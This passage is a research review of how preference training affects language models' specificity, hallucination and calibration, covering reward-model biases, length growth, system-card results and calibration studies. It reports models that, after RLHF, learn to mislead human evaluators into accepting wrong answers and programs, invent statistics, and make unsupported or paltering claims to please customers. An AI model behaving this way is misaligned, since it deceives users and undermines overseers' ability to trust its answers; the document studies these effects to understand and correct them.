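Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. In the birthday calculation, a false date benefits when raters seldom detect the error. A broad statement such as "exercise supports health" has hardly any errors to detect, and if it also looks comprehensive, it can earn the bonus that the calculation gave to the exact date.

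A preference of 61% is modest, however. With 100 questions, the margin of error for a single reward model would be about 10 points either way. Skywork's Llama 8B model scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged one far more consistently, in almost 98% of MMLU comparisons. Format may also have contributed to the preference, since the vague answer in the example was organized under headings, and in a separate test the reward models scored the more structured version of an answer higher 89.5% of the time. The difference between the reward models and the human judges is more striking than the preference itself, but those judges were three of the researchers.

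To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected comparisons from the training data in which neither answer was vague. They had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, then trained the reward models further to prefer the original chosen answer to the vague version. After training on 1,000 of these comparisons, the reward models chose vague answers 29.8 points less often (95% interval 16.5 to 43.2). Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0), and overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

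The method did not help with sycophancy or list formatting, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. Disagreement with people rose slightly for both features, but neither rise was statistically significant. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first searches for the features that influence a particular reward model. It then uses the same kind of training pair, adding a suspect feature to the rejected answer and leaving the chosen one unchanged.

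### Tests with added detail

Other researchers have added detail to the worse of two answers to see whether that answer then wins. *OffsetBias* included an early test with only 28 comparisons. GPT-4o still chose the better answer in 92.9% of them, GPT-3.5 in 60.7%, and PandaLM, a small model trained as a judge, in 14.3%.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports a larger version from 2026. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed concrete details, such as figures and technical terms, from the answer people had preferred and added them to the other one. A stronger model then discarded any pair in which the edits had changed which answer was better, leaving 362 comparisons. The researchers did the same with assertive wording. The table shows how often a judge that had originally picked the better answer switched to the worse one.

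| Judge | Assertive wording | Concrete detail |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B (reward model) | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 8B (older reward model) | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B (reward model) | 20.7% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Prometheus 7B (trained as a judge) | 68.4% | 68.6% |

Concrete detail therefore misled some reward models and small judges quite often, but it very rarely misled the strongest general-purpose models. Some of the switches are probably noise from the rewriting. Across all its tests, the newer Skywork model switched from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. The better answer had also lost its own details, which may have made it less useful.

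Skywork's newer Llama model had very different results in this test and in Fein and colleagues'. Assertive wording changed only 6.3% of its correct verdicts in this test, while a hedge lowered its accuracy by 27.1 points in theirs. This is probably because the answers in this test came from general requests and differed in many ways, whereas those in Fein and colleagues' test were short and differed in little except the hedge and the answer itself. Questions about birthdays are more like Fein and colleagues' test, because when a reward model can't identify the correct date, almost nothing except the hedge is left to affect its score.

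Citations are another way to add detail. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that four model judges favoured diverse citations in answers to research questions more strongly than people did, by 5 to 8 points in win rate. The judges could not look up the cited work. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests invented detail more directly by adding fabricated studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to false answers. As with fake references, though, a judge could fail this test because the answer appears authoritative, not because it is detailed.

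### Sounding certain while saying little

A reward model can both penalize hedges and favor broad claims. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" has no hedge and almost no detail, so it sounds certain and gives a rater nothing to mark as wrong. A reward model with both tendencies would score it above "Exercise probably reduces visceral fat", which is more specific and includes a hedge.

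This weakens the claim that preference training rewards specificity in general. For open-ended questions, a model could earn more reward by covering more topics in less depth, which would leave fewer details to get wrong. The evidence on hedges is much stronger, but by itself it gives reason to expect only that models will sound more confident.

The results on vagueness and on concrete detail are harder to reconcile, but the two tests changed different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers covering many topics with answers covering one in depth, while the later test added figures and technical terms to an existing answer. A reward model that scores thorough-looking answers higher could reward both the longer list of topics and the extra figures. If so, an answer that covered eight topics and gave an invented percentage for each would score especially well.

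Neither test shows how reward models score answers to a question such as "When was Mark Bils born?". The question has only one topic, so an answer can't gain from breadth, and "1958" is less exact than "22 March 1958" without being evasive. The test suggested earlier for human raters, which compares the year with a true full date and then with a false one, would also work for reward models. If the false date scored about as high as the true one and both scored well above the year, the reward model would be rewarding unsupported detail.

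Such a test would be especially useful after a reward model has been trained to penalize vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs teach a reward model to score broad answers lower, but they include no answers that are specific and false. A reward model trained on these pairs might therefore score "22 March 1958" higher than it did before.

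## What preference training does to the answers themselves

A reward model's preferences affect users only if training changes the language model's answers. A comparison of the same model before and after training can measure how long the answers are, how many claims they contain, how exact those claims are or how many are true. One of these can change without the others. Suppose a model's answers each contain 10 claims before training, 8 of them true, and 20 claims afterwards, 16 of them true. The model's factual precision (the share of its claims that are true) hasn't changed, but each answer now contains four false claims instead of two.

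### Longer answers

Early RLHF made answers much longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical forum answers, and RLCD contains synthetic conversations. The researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band to find out how much of the gain came from length.

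| Training data | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored hardly any better after training than before. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting answers beat the starting model's in 56% of comparisons, close to the 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may be biased towards long answers.

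Training with the length-only reward seems to have changed more than length. On WebGPT, the trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, but those answers won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive.

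More description can mean more claims, but the experiment did not measure the number of claims or whether they were true. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length and the same share were true, the WebGPT answers would contain 2.3 times as many false claims after training. The extra text could also be explanation or padding. This growth in length may be less typical now, since several newer reward models score the shorter of two correct solutions higher.

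### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether models' answers were correct and whether people could still tell. In a reading task, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a DeepSeek model wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test in the benchmark.

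The researchers then trained both models further with PPO. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate the evaluators, who had mostly written a few simple tests in a pilot study.

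Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage available. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in outputs people accepted | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
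|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24.1 percentage points in the reading task and 18.3 points in programming, while the models' correctness barely improved. Readers now accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than chance. Neither group had become careless, since the readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

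The birthday calculation assumed a fixed detection rate, but here training lowered it. If we count a wrong answer as detected whenever readers did not accept it, the rate fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward model and from 53% to 30% with the second. That is about the level below which the full date earned more than the year in the birthday calculation. A developer who collected new ratings of a model trained this way could therefore get less reliable ratings than before.

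The imperfect rewards seem to have caused the change. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and fully working programs, correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

Some of the convincing arguments contained exact figures. One quoted an estimate that open-access publishing would add $16 billion a year to the US economy, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of the "statement and statistics". Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. But they observed invented evidence both before and after training, and the main difference they found was how convincing it was. They give examples but don't count such details, so the experiment doesn't show that training made answers more exact.

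### Missing text in the reading task

Other researchers later examined the code for the reading task and found that, during training, it cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 89% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

The reward models could not check the answers either. According to an appendix to the original paper, the first reward model received the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the passage. The second didn't receive the passage during training with PPO. Both could therefore reward a plausible argument but could not reliably reward a correct answer. Even before RLHF, the language model chose option B 88.5% of the time. In the new researchers' runs of the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

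The new researchers then fixed the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B because it could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's instructions to explain how to distinguish real quotations of the passage from invented ones. Correctness rose above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

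With the shortened passages restored but the other changes kept, correctness stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the choice of model or the new instructions may also have affected how training went wrong.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They said that people with limited time can't check a long passage either, and that they had used a reward model without the passage to imitate such people. They also said that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. But the paper had presented the setup as standard and had not mentioned the shortened passages.

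The reanalysis did not repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers still stands. But the reading task no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result, since most developers would try to give both models the text a question depends on. The programming result is less affected. The code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones, but nobody has yet shown how much that mattered.

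The reading task, though flawed, is still relevant to questions about exact birthdays. ChatGPT did not have Mark Bils's date of birth, and a reward model without a reference can't check one. Similarly, in the reading task, neither the model arguing about a passage nor the reward model judging the argument had access to the passage. The experiment is therefore some evidence about training on questions that neither model can answer. It can't show how common such questions are in real preference data, where the size of the effect may be quite different.

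### Claims about missing information

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how often a model claims something it has no evidence for. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to the truth. In the main experiment, a language model acted as a shopping assistant. Customers could see only the products' prices and asked about a feature, such as 5G support. The researchers edited the assistant's product description so that the feature was present, absent or unspecified.

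The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction.

| Information available to the assistant | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the description didn't specify the feature, the share of answers that left the matter open fell from 62.3% to 9.7% after preference training. The model and questions were the same, and the change is far too large to be noise. This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to make unsupported claims when the people rating it can't check them.

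A tendency to tell customers what they want to hear could explain much of this result, though. The customer wants the cheapest product to have the feature, so a false "yes" is also the most welcome answer. The model even learned to contradict a description that ruled the feature out. Someone asking for Bils's birthday has no reason to hope for 22 March, so training would reward inventing that date less than inventing 5G support.

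The experiment measured whether claims were supported, not how exact they were. "Yes, it supports 5G" is no more specific than "No, it doesn't". A small change would make the setup a good test of exactness. For example, the description could give a battery's life as "several hours", and the customer could ask for the number.

### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang and colleagues also asked whether training had confused the model or had only loosened the connection between what it believed and what it claimed. They estimated its belief in a statement, *p*, from the probability it gave to "true" in a multiple-choice question. They then recorded whether its answer claimed the statement was true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0) and calculated the Bullshit Index:

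$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \left|r_{pb}(p, y)\right|$$

Here *r<sub>pb</sub>* is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are unrelated. A model that consistently lied, claiming the opposite of what it believed, would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that the model mainly became less likely to report the truth faithfully, rather than less able to tell what was true. This matters for the hypothesis because a model that still represents its uncertainty internally could in principle be trained to express it.

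The index can rise even if the model's claims still follow its beliefs to some extent. For example, suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it also claims that the third is true, the index rises to about 0.35, even though the model still denies only the statement it rated least likely. A model that had only become more likely to say "yes" could therefore appear indifferent to truth. The rise still matters here because it shows that the model made more claims that its own probabilities did not support.

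### Vague answers increased too

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language. Unverified claims are statements made without evidence. Paltering uses true statements to mislead, as when an assistant praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance. Weasel words avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases."

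All four became more common after RLHF. The table gives the increases for the shopping task, for 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, and for political questions.

| Kind of language | Shopping | Other assistants | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

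Weasel words make answers less specific, so their increase is evidence against the idea that preference training simply makes answers more exact. They increased less in the shopping task than in the other two. Vague answers may work better when a firm one could displease someone, as it often would in politics, while a customer with a simple question is happier with a "yes". The increase in weasel words also fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models often favour broad answers over specific ones.

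The increase is harder to reconcile with the penalty that reward models place on hedges, since "may" appears both in hedges and in the wording that increased. A reward model could penalize an admission of possible error, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1958," and still reward "Studies suggest our product may help," which relies on the authority of unnamed studies and admits no specific doubt.

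These counts are less reliable than the results on product features, because it is much harder to judge whether an answer contains empty rhetoric than whether it claims that a phone has 5G. OpenAI's o3-mini did the counting. People who judged the same kinds of answers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), and o3-mini matched the majority of them 70% to 90% of the time.

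Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language reduced the value customers got from their purchases. An unverified claim did about as much damage after RLHF as before, so the extra harm came from their greater number. Paltering, which misleads people with true statements, did nearly twice as much damage per answer after RLHF. Fact-checking individual claims would miss it because the statements are true.

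### More claims without a known change in preference training

A model can make more unsupported claims for reasons unrelated to human preferences. In its April 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests) for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI compared them with the earlier o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, which asks for public facts about people. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones.

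The last column of the table is the share of questions left after subtracting the right and wrong answers. This assumes that both rates are shares of all questions, as their totals suggest.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Remainder, probably unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
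| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered a larger share of the questions than o1, by 29 percentage points. Right answers rose by 12 points and wrong ones by 17, so the additional answers were wrong more often than not. Of the questions each model answered, o1 got about 75% right and o3 about 64%. o3 scores higher when only right answers count, but o1 leads by 0.31 to 0.26 when each error subtracts a point. o4-mini's errors probably have a different source because, as OpenAI points out, smaller models know less.

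OpenAI did not identify the cause and called for more research. It trained both o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on their reasoning. Developers often do this with a checker that marks final answers right or wrong, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Like right-or-wrong benchmarks, that training can reward guessing. o3 may have had more of this training than o1, or different preference training, but the card doesn't give enough detail to tell.

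### Current system cards

Some of the newest results distinguish between a model answering fewer questions and knowing more. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. OpenAI found the same pattern in o3, and the cause is unknown in both cases.

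Claude Fable 5 also showed that a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess too often. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, a factual test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, but ranked only 15th on a separate measure of how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining or admitting ignorance. It still came first on the combined index, so its higher accuracy outweighed the extra guessing.

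A low error rate can also come mostly from abstaining. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on a difficult test in 12 languages. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions, the lowest rate of any model compared, and answered "Unsure" on 55.2%. It answered the other 44.8%, and about 27% of those answers were wrong. These figures show that the model was cautious, but not that it was "well-calibrated", as the summary describes it.

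For longer answers, the comparable problem is how many claims each one makes. Aigazine gives figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, measured on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. From GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2, the share of incorrect claims fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 47%, and the share of responses with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a relative drop of 34%.

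GPT-5.2's responses may have made more claims, which could explain the gap by giving each response more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent and all major, the figures would imply about six claims per response for GPT-5.1 and seven for GPT-5.2. Neither assumption is probably exactly true, so the calculation is only suggestive. But the lower error rate per claim is good evidence that GPT-5.2 did not improve merely by saying less. Reporting the average number of claims per response would show how much it changed.

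Some more recent results are no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on hallucinations, with a subsection on cases flagged by users. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so a test based on these cases will tend to miss plausible wrong dates, the errors that preference training is most likely to reward. The card also includes results from an internal hallucination benchmark, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

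*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment, based on a biology exercise, that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is "poorly calibrated" about how novel an idea is and which technical details matter. The model often cited research that was only superficially relevant. A real, accurate citation can still make an idea seem better supported than it is, and a count of false claims would not include it.

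Counting abstentions also misses answers a model gives without showing its doubt. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Some of those answers may have been correct. Finding such cases requires comparing the model's expressed confidence with its chance of being right on each question.

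## Calibration before and after preference training

Multiple-choice questions make confidence easy to measure, because researchers can read off the probability that a model gives each option. The best-known before-and-after comparison of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options on part of the MMLU exam with how often those options were right. Before post-training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error (ECE), was 0.007, or less than one percentage point. Afterwards it was 0.074, about ten times as high.

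### What the GPT-4 result leaves open

OpenAI's two plots show the model only before and after post-training, which covers everything a developer does after pretraining. They can't show how much the raters' preferences contributed to the difference between them. The later plot is labeled "ppo", the name of the reinforcement learning algorithm, but OpenAI did not publish a plot for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone. Some of the reward also came from classifiers that checked replies to safety-related requests against a written rubric, not from human comparisons.

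A loss of knowledge does not explain why GPT-4's calibration got worse after RLHF. The base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and RLHF greatly improved the model's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Developers have rarely repeated the measurement in public. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

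Outside researchers can compare the two versions of a model when its developer releases both. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) does this for six open models on MMLU. It tests the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format, which marks text as coming from the user or the assistant. The table gives the ECE of the models' probabilities for the answer options.

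| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

All six models became less calibrated, although their accuracy rose. The chat format accounts for only 2.7 points of the 15.8-point average increase. The other 13.1 come from post-training, which again combines several stages.

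### Why maximizing reward concentrates probability

Pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model different reasons to assign a probability. Suppose each question in a set has two possible answers, such as 1957 and 1958, and the model's favourite is right 70% of the time. The model can't tell which questions belong to the other 30%. Pretraining penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If it gives its favourite a probability of *q*, its average loss is

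$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

If a claim is true in 70% of cases and the model gives it probability *q*, the model's average log loss is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. At 0.99 the loss is 1.39, more than twice as high, because the loss is very large in the 30% of cases in which the model is wrong. Pretraining minimizes this loss, so it pushes the model towards the true frequencies.

Now suppose that training instead gives the model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its average reward is

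$$R(q) = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which keeps rising until *q* reaches 1. A model that samples its answers gets 58% right when *q* is 0.7 and 70% right when *q* is 1, so always giving the favourite is the better policy. With the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β at 0.1, the best value of *q* is about 0.99. The favourite is still right only 70% of the time, so a gap of 29 points has opened between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

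The grader in this example makes no mistakes and does not favour confidence or detail. Human preferences can have the same effect. If people prefer the model's most likely answer 60% of the time, the reward gap is also about 0.4.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame poor calibration on this process, which they call preference collapse. For a chosen answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, the tuned model's preference exceeds the raters':

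$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

They argue that this behavior spreads from the training pairs to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

DPO can produce the same result without a reward model. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) note in *Know When You're Wrong* that DPO, like pretraining, fits probabilities to data, but the data are choices between answers. The DPO objective depends on how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the other's, so it does not tie an answer's probability to how often that answer is right.

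### How much of the damage is reversible

Simply raising the temperature can undo much of this concentration. Temperature, *T*, controls how evenly a model spreads its probability. Raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling flattens the distribution when *T* is above 1, without changing the order of the answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. The researchers described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair.

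The two-answer example shows that a single temperature should work when the reward is larger for answers that are more often right. If the model's favourite answer is right 70% of the time, a temperature of 5.7 brings its tuned probability of 99% back to 70%. A favourite that is right 60% of the time needs a temperature of 5.9, and one that is right 90% of the time needs 4.6, so one setting would do fairly well for all three.

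A bonus for detail could cause damage that temperature can't reverse. Suppose an exact answer has a probability of 30% under the starting model and receives a bonus of 0.4. Training would raise its probability to 96%, and no temperature could bring it back to 30%, because it would still be the most likely answer. Kadavath and colleagues' result therefore suggests that, on their tasks, RLHF mostly widened the gaps between the answers' probabilities without changing their order.

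A single temperature is not always enough to correct calibration after RLHF. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the shift in calibration varies, so they trained a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three tests. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the base model's better-calibrated confidence to correct the post-trained model, so it needs no labelled answers.

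Even extreme probabilities can retain useful information. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. After the researchers recalibrated GPT-4o's confidence, its expected calibration error was at most 4.8% on every test.

Xiao and colleagues instead retrained the models by fine-tuning them on multiple-choice questions with known answers from the relevant field, such as medicine. The researchers added a second step for models that would otherwise lose calibration as they became more accurate. This step groups questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each group, and trains the confidence towards that accuracy. Across several models and alignment methods, ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. The method requires correct answers in the field of interest,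 and it corrects the probability the model gives each answer letter, not the wording or detail of a written reply.

### Which training steps preserve calibration

Most real questions are not multiple-choice, and a model can phrase one answer in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured confidence in the meaning of an answer. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

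More than 650 evaluations covered trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the smallest. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are well calibrated because pretraining corrects miscalibration that is easy to fix. If a model were 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by assigning slightly less probability to its most likely answers. Pretraining should produce this improvement, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. In an experiment with Qwen2.5 models, those that learned to make this prediction more easily were also better calibrated.

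A model that reasons step by step often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. A model can therefore be miscalibrated without any post-training, and it can be underconfident rather than overconfident.

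The most useful comparison for the preference hypothesis is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Much of the miscalibration therefore came from the preference stage, at least for this family of models. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause was the content of the preferences or the way DPO uses them.

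Xie, Liu and Yao compared three training methods by applying each to Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, with the same data from seven benchmarks. One was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and makes those that score above average more likely. The last column shows how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

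| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie, Liu and Yao write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but ECE fell after both, and only DPO made separation worse. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. The gains in accuracy are large enough to explain most of the drop. The experiment's evidence that GRPO and DPO harmed calibration is much weaker than its evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair it.

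When a model's confidence is concentrated, it does little to distinguish one question from another. Xie, Liu and Yao had such a model look up a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so its confidence was between those values on fewer than 6% of questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

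### When supervised fine-tuning causes drift

Supervised fine-tuning does not always improve calibration. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Chiwei Zhu and colleagues (2023) identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) examines another possible cause, how the fine-tuning data relate to the model's existing knowledge. Neither explanation depends on preference comparisons.

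These findings are compatible with the repair by Xie, Liu and Yao, because the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on the examples the model learns to match. For mathematics and trivia, they used the model's own correct answers as examples. When they used the original solutions from a mathematics dataset instead, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. A model fine-tuned on full birth dates for people it knows little about could learn to supply full dates in general, even if no rater had preferred one.

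### Confidence in a model's own answers

Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that when models tuned with human feedback were asked how sure they were, the confidence they stated in words or numbers was better calibrated than their token probabilities. If this is right, preference training may damage the calibration of token probabilities more than it damages a model's ability to report its uncertainty.

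The newer experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had less encouraging results. When they asked the six post-trained models for a percentage in the chat format, the average ECE was 0.61, compared with 0.39 for the base models. It was also far above the 0.22 for token probabilities, but that comparison is biased against stated confidence because the models had to rate all four options separately, including wrong ones they would never have chosen, and the four ratings didn't have to add up to 100%.

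Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Across the six models, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for answers in the assistant's message, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. When the four options appeared as GPT-5.2's own answers, its confidence in them added up to between 198% and 315% on average.

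Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, since a sycophantic model should rate the user's answer higher. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. They recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence rating, which reduced overconfidence without retraining. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training created the bias.

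### Overconfidence without human preferences

Reinforcement learning can make a model more confident even when no person or reward model judges its answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with RLVR, which uses a right-or-wrong checker, and GRPO, with eight solutions to each problem. The model's average confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

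The table shows averages over five mathematics tests. Ma and colleagues expected ECE to fall as accuracy rose, so they added a measure of overconfidence that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Measure | Token probabilities: before, after | Stated confidence: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0%, 60.4% | 46.4%, 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311, 0.248 | 0.435, 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312, 0.362 | 0.426, 0.363 |
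| Separation | 0.796, 0.749 | 0.609, 0.532 |

Whether calibration got worse after preference training depends on the measure. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved for both token probabilities and stated confidence. Overconfidence rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. Both became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence ended up barely better than chance.

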